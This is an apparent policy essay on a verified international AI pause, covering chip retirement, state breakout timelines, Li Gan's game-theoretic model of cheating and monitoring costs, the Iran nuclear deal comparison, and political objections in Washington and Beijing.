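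*The Closing Window* rates how easily governments could reverse each of these changes. A state's refusal of inspections is reversible, because a later government can accept them. Losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods is almost impossible to reverse.

The paper gives the same rating to the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the leading models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. If such a model existed when the pause began, governments would have to find clusters of a few GPUs as well as those large enough for training, and none of the physical signs they look for would help them find clusters that small.

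## Judging whether states would keep to the agreement for ten years

A government can attempt an overt breakout, in which it leaves the pause openly, without hiding any chips, and races to finish a stronger model. The other governments would know almost at once, so the outcome would depend on how quickly the departing government could finish the model and how quickly anyone could stop it or catch up.

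### The steps of a breakout

A government could withdraw almost immediately by giving formal notice or refusing to admit inspectors, but it would then need chips for training. In the first year or two, most of the old chips would still be in data centres running approved models, and operators could probably switch them to training within weeks. By the eighth year, if the old chips had been replaced as planned, the government would have to recover them or make new ones.

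Making new chips that can train models would be easier than it sounds, because a hardwired pause keeps the factories open. A factory that makes inference-only chips has working machines and trained staff, and could return to an old design. Suppose, as before, that a Chinese factory processes 3,000 wafers a week, with 20 chips per wafer, and that each chip has a third of an H100's capacity. Making a million H100-equivalents would take about 50 weeks, plus the few months that each wafer spends in production.

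Suppose the last frontier run before the pause used a million H100-equivalents for three months, and the forbidden model needs ten times as much effective compute. Suppose also that a country had two million H100-equivalents when the pause began, roughly China's stock at the end of 2025, and breaks the agreement after five years. The table shows how long its training run would then take.

| Training chips left | g = 2 | g = 3 |
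|---|---|---|
| 2 million (none retired) | 14 days | 2 days |
| 200,000 (90% retired) | 4.7 months | 19 days |
| 20,000 (99% retired) | 3.9 years | 6 months |

The shortest times are unrealistic because developers cannot speed up a run indefinitely by adding chips. But without retirement, by the fifth year the training run would hardly delay a breakout.

How easily a government could break the agreement also depends on what it does with its retired chips. It can reconnect chips it has only switched off and break the seals on chips stored at home. It can't get back chips it has transferred abroad unless the new holder returns them. Destroying the chips is safest, because the government would then have to wait for a factory to make replacements.

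Retirement also raises a question of fairness. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If both countries retired 90 per cent, the American companies would keep 1.6 million and China about 200,000. The United States would have to retire almost 99 per cent to bring its companies down to 200,000 too. China might well reject equal percentage cuts, and the US Senate might well reject cuts to equal totals.

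The other governments could respond by cutting off supplies, by sabotage or force, or by resuming their own training. Resuming training requires chips, so a government that had destroyed all of its own would struggle to do so. The working group's report discusses strategic insurance against being left behind. One form would be a small reserve of training chips on each side, under joint seal. If the reserves were equal, the side that broke the seal first would gain only the time the other took to follow. But any reserve large enough for a response is also large enough for a breakout, and it becomes more useful every year that training efficiency improves.

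### How growing compute shortens the time to react

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time a government would have. The violator in his model starts in secret but uses a country's main AI programme, so the results also apply to a country that leaves the agreement openly. The only difference is that the other side finds out without delay.

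The model has a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Both countries pause with the leader at 0 and the follower six months behind. If the follower then cheats, it advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. When a is constant, the time it needs to catch up is

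T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

Because a rises as compute grows, the 12 months needed at the start of the pause become fewer if the follower cheats later.

Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Cheating is tempting because 3.2 is more than 2.5. If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. A chance p of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating if

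3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. That is a fairly low bar, and a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success.

As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p at 32 per cent, and monitoring costs more. Each country compares what it would have left after paying for monitoring with the 1.0 it would get from racing.

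| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. If a government needs two months to restart its programme, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. If both sides commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 because the pause is more valuable.

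A closely matched rival catches up sooner. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. A hardwired pause could create this situation, because retiring chips until both sides had equally few would remove the leader's advantage in compute. The total number of chips would have to fall far enough to offset that loss.

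Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the dates are very sensitive to the inputs, so they should not be taken as forecasts. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. The leader's threat to restart is then not credible, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

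The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, so the follower would have gained little if only the final result mattered. The finding that a growing chip supply shortens the time to react is much more secure than any of the dates.

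### Applying the result to Plan A

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last from 2035 to 2040. If it began in January 2035, month 18.9 would fall in the summer of 2036, with almost three and a half years left. In a slower version of Gan's scenario, doubling the planned pause does not change the date. Extending his catch-up calculation to the end of a five-year pause gives about 1.1 months, hardly enough time for two governments to agree on what they have seen. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last about three of the five years.

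Plan A has some advantages over the example. The agreement would start in 2029, giving inspectors six years to develop their methods before the pause, which might make monitoring much cheaper. Compute is also unlikely to keep doubling every six months until 2040, since that would multiply it by about a thousand during the pause alone.

On the other hand, Gan's pause begins with AI that can automate engineering, while Plan A's begins with AI at the level of top human experts. In his model, research at that level is ten times as fast for the same compute. Suppose two equal rivals pause, and either would gain a decisive lead from the progress its programme makes in the first 12 months at full speed. If they paused at the level of top experts instead, and the same relationship continued to hold, that much progress would take only about seven weeks.

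### What halting chip production changes

Gan does not examine a pause in which factories stop making training chips. As an illustration, the table below applies his catch-up equation to that case, assuming that a gain in training efficiency helps the follower as much as an equivalent increase in chips. Catch-up times are in months, and the last column shows when they fall below the 6.9 months required for cooperation in his example.

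| Change in chips and efficiency | Start | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Below 6.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double every six months, no efficiency gains | 12.0 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.04 | After 1.6 years |
| No new chips, g = 3 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | After 2.1 years |
| No new chips, g = 2 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 1.1 | After 3.5 years |
| No new chips, g = 1.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 | After 6.2 years |
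| Chips retired as fast as efficiency improves | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | Never |

Halting chip production helps little at g = 3. A threefold gain in efficiency is nearly as useful to the follower as the yearly quadrupling of chips in Gan's scenario. The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because his model already counts better methods as part of research, and a pause that restricted research would lower g.

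Retiring old chips makes a much larger difference. At g = 2, the catch-up time stays constant if governments retire half of the remaining training chips every year, which would leave about a thousandth after ten years. At g = 3, they would have to retire two-thirds every year, and a country that started with two million chips would have 34 at the end. Cutting nine-tenths of the follower's chips on the first day would also help, raising its catch-up time from 15 months to about 24 if efficiency did not improve.

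A hardwired pause could therefore give governments more time to react than Plan A, provided they retire chips on schedule. Retiring them a few years late would leave both sides exposed while each was deciding whether to trust the other.

### Pausing earlier to leave more warning

To leave themselves time to react, governments could also set the capability limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from any permitted model would need at least a specified period to reach a dangerous capability. A limit just below that capability would leave little warning. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months at full speed and the second half takes only three.

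One version of the proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years. The margin is wide because nobody can estimate the time accurately. Governments that estimate three years would still have time to act if the true figure were one year, but governments that plan for one year might not if it were four months. The limit on permitted models would also change. If someone published a more efficient training method, governments could order the deletion of the most capable permitted models and return to weaker ones. That would be difficult if the models to be deleted were wired into millions of chips.

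The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. Retiring and transferring old chips would serve the same purpose. A low limit on AI capability would also resemble the low enrichment limit, which mattered because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

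The comparison with Iran is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but there is no agreed measure of how close a country is to building a dangerous AI model. Iran had no bomb, while the United States and China already have frontier models and large stocks of chips. Iran also faced a group of stronger powers that could restore sanctions if it cheated, whereas no outside group has that kind of power over both the United States and China.

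The most worrying part of the comparison is how the Iran nuclear deal ended. The United States withdrew in May 2018, less than three years after the deal was signed, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. A change of president was enough to end the agreement, even though its technical side had worked. A ten-year AI pause starting in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections.

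### What would keep states in

Besides its technical conditions, the working group's plan has political ones: leaders must cooperate and be willing to retire or transfer their old chips. The second condition is more demanding because leaders can later withdraw their cooperation but cannot quickly recover destroyed chips.

In return, each country would learn that its rival had stopped too. Krueger says the plan can work "without trusting China", which is right in the sense that inspectors and physical limits would replace promises. The plan would still require confidence that the Chinese government would keep admitting the inspectors. Countries would also keep their AI services. *The Closing Window* warns that if countries distrusted the monitoring, they might have to switch their chips off.

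Access to inference-only chips could give countries a reason to keep to the agreement. If the chips cannot train frontier models, the United States would have less reason to keep them from China, and Chinese companies could buy far more computing power than they can now. A country that broke the agreement might lose its supply. This threat would weaken after the replacement, because the chips a country had already installed would keep working.

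The costs would fall on particular companies. AI developers would lose the prospect of selling better models, and chipmakers would have to give up some of their most profitable products. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit among the obstacles even to the milder slowdown that industry leaders proposed in September 2026. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year. Investors who had bought shares on the promise of rapid growth would be a powerful lobby for ending a pause early.

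### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Huamani and Chan also say the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. This opposition is a serious obstacle because no international agreement could begin without the president, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after 2028.

Krueger replies that the politics are changing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda in the new Congress. Krueger also cites polling in which 70 per cent of Democrats support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. But if support for a pause becomes mainly Democratic, the agreement could be as vulnerable to the next election as the Iran deal was.

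Some Chinese researchers prefer targeted safeguards to a general halt. These would address particular dangers and let development continue, which is attractive to a country that is behind. Supporters of a pause can answer that targeted safeguards work only for dangers that someone has already identified, and that a foreign inspector can count chips more easily than check how a model will behave. We can't infer from either view what the Chinese government would accept. It might prefer to catch up before agreeing to anything, or it might welcome a pause that stopped the American lead from growing.

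An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests that a slowdown might be harder to agree on than the Cold War's nuclear weapons treaties. Those treaties limited weapons that governments owned and that had no commercial use. Private companies own most AI chips and make money from them every day.

### Amodei's objection and the fear of surveillance

In a passage Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

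The first reason is a strong argument against an American pause that China does not join, but a much weaker one against a verified pause by both countries. Amodei seems to accept this distinction. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he said in December that the United States should pause only if China did too, and that the chances were "very low" but "we should try". His second reason applies to any pause. People would keep their current AI services but wait longer for medical and scientific advances that depended on better models, and some would die waiting. Whether a pause is worth this harm depends largely on his third reason, the belief that developers can make AI safe without a long pause.

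Max Hodak, founder of the brain-implant company Science Corporation, warns that a pause would lead to a surveillance state. This seems exaggerated for the early years, because inspectors would mainly watch chip factories and large data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector.

The warning becomes more plausible as training efficiency improves. A run that needed a million H100-equivalents at the start of the pause would need about 17,000 ten years later at g = 1.5, and about 1,000 at g = 2. At g = 3 it would need 17, which fit in three ordinary servers. To prevent that run, governments would have to search universities, small companies and perhaps homes, or restrict what researchers could publish. Retiring nearly all the old chips early would leave far fewer to find and reduce the need for such searches. If many chips escaped retirement, governments would have to choose between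 intrusive enforcement and ending the pause.

### The case for many years

The AI Futures Project accepts that a long international slowdown would be hard to achieve but argues for trying anyway. Lifland does not think researchers will know with high confidence within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), even if AI speeds up the work. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while the two governments negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

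The United States could start a pause alone with less risk than it might seem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. In Gan's scenario, the United States could stop for up to 12 months without losing its lead. A 12-month pause by the United States alone would lower the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27 per cent, and only a joint pause could safely continue beyond 12 months.

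In *Agreements Have a Clock*, continuing the pause greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, as long as both countries use the time for safety research. The probability falls to 7 per cent after a joint pause of two years, 2.3 per cent after three and 1.5 per cent after four. These figures support Lifland's view less than they appear to, because Gan takes the starting risk and several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. He also assumes that the danger from both programmes ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If each programme remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 per cent, mainly because the country that is behind does less safety research.

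Under Gan's more favourable assumption, nearly all of the benefit comes in the first three years. In that case, a ten-year agreement that collapsed in its fourth year could still have prevented most of the risk, if governments had funded safety research from the start and the collapse did not set off a faster race than before.
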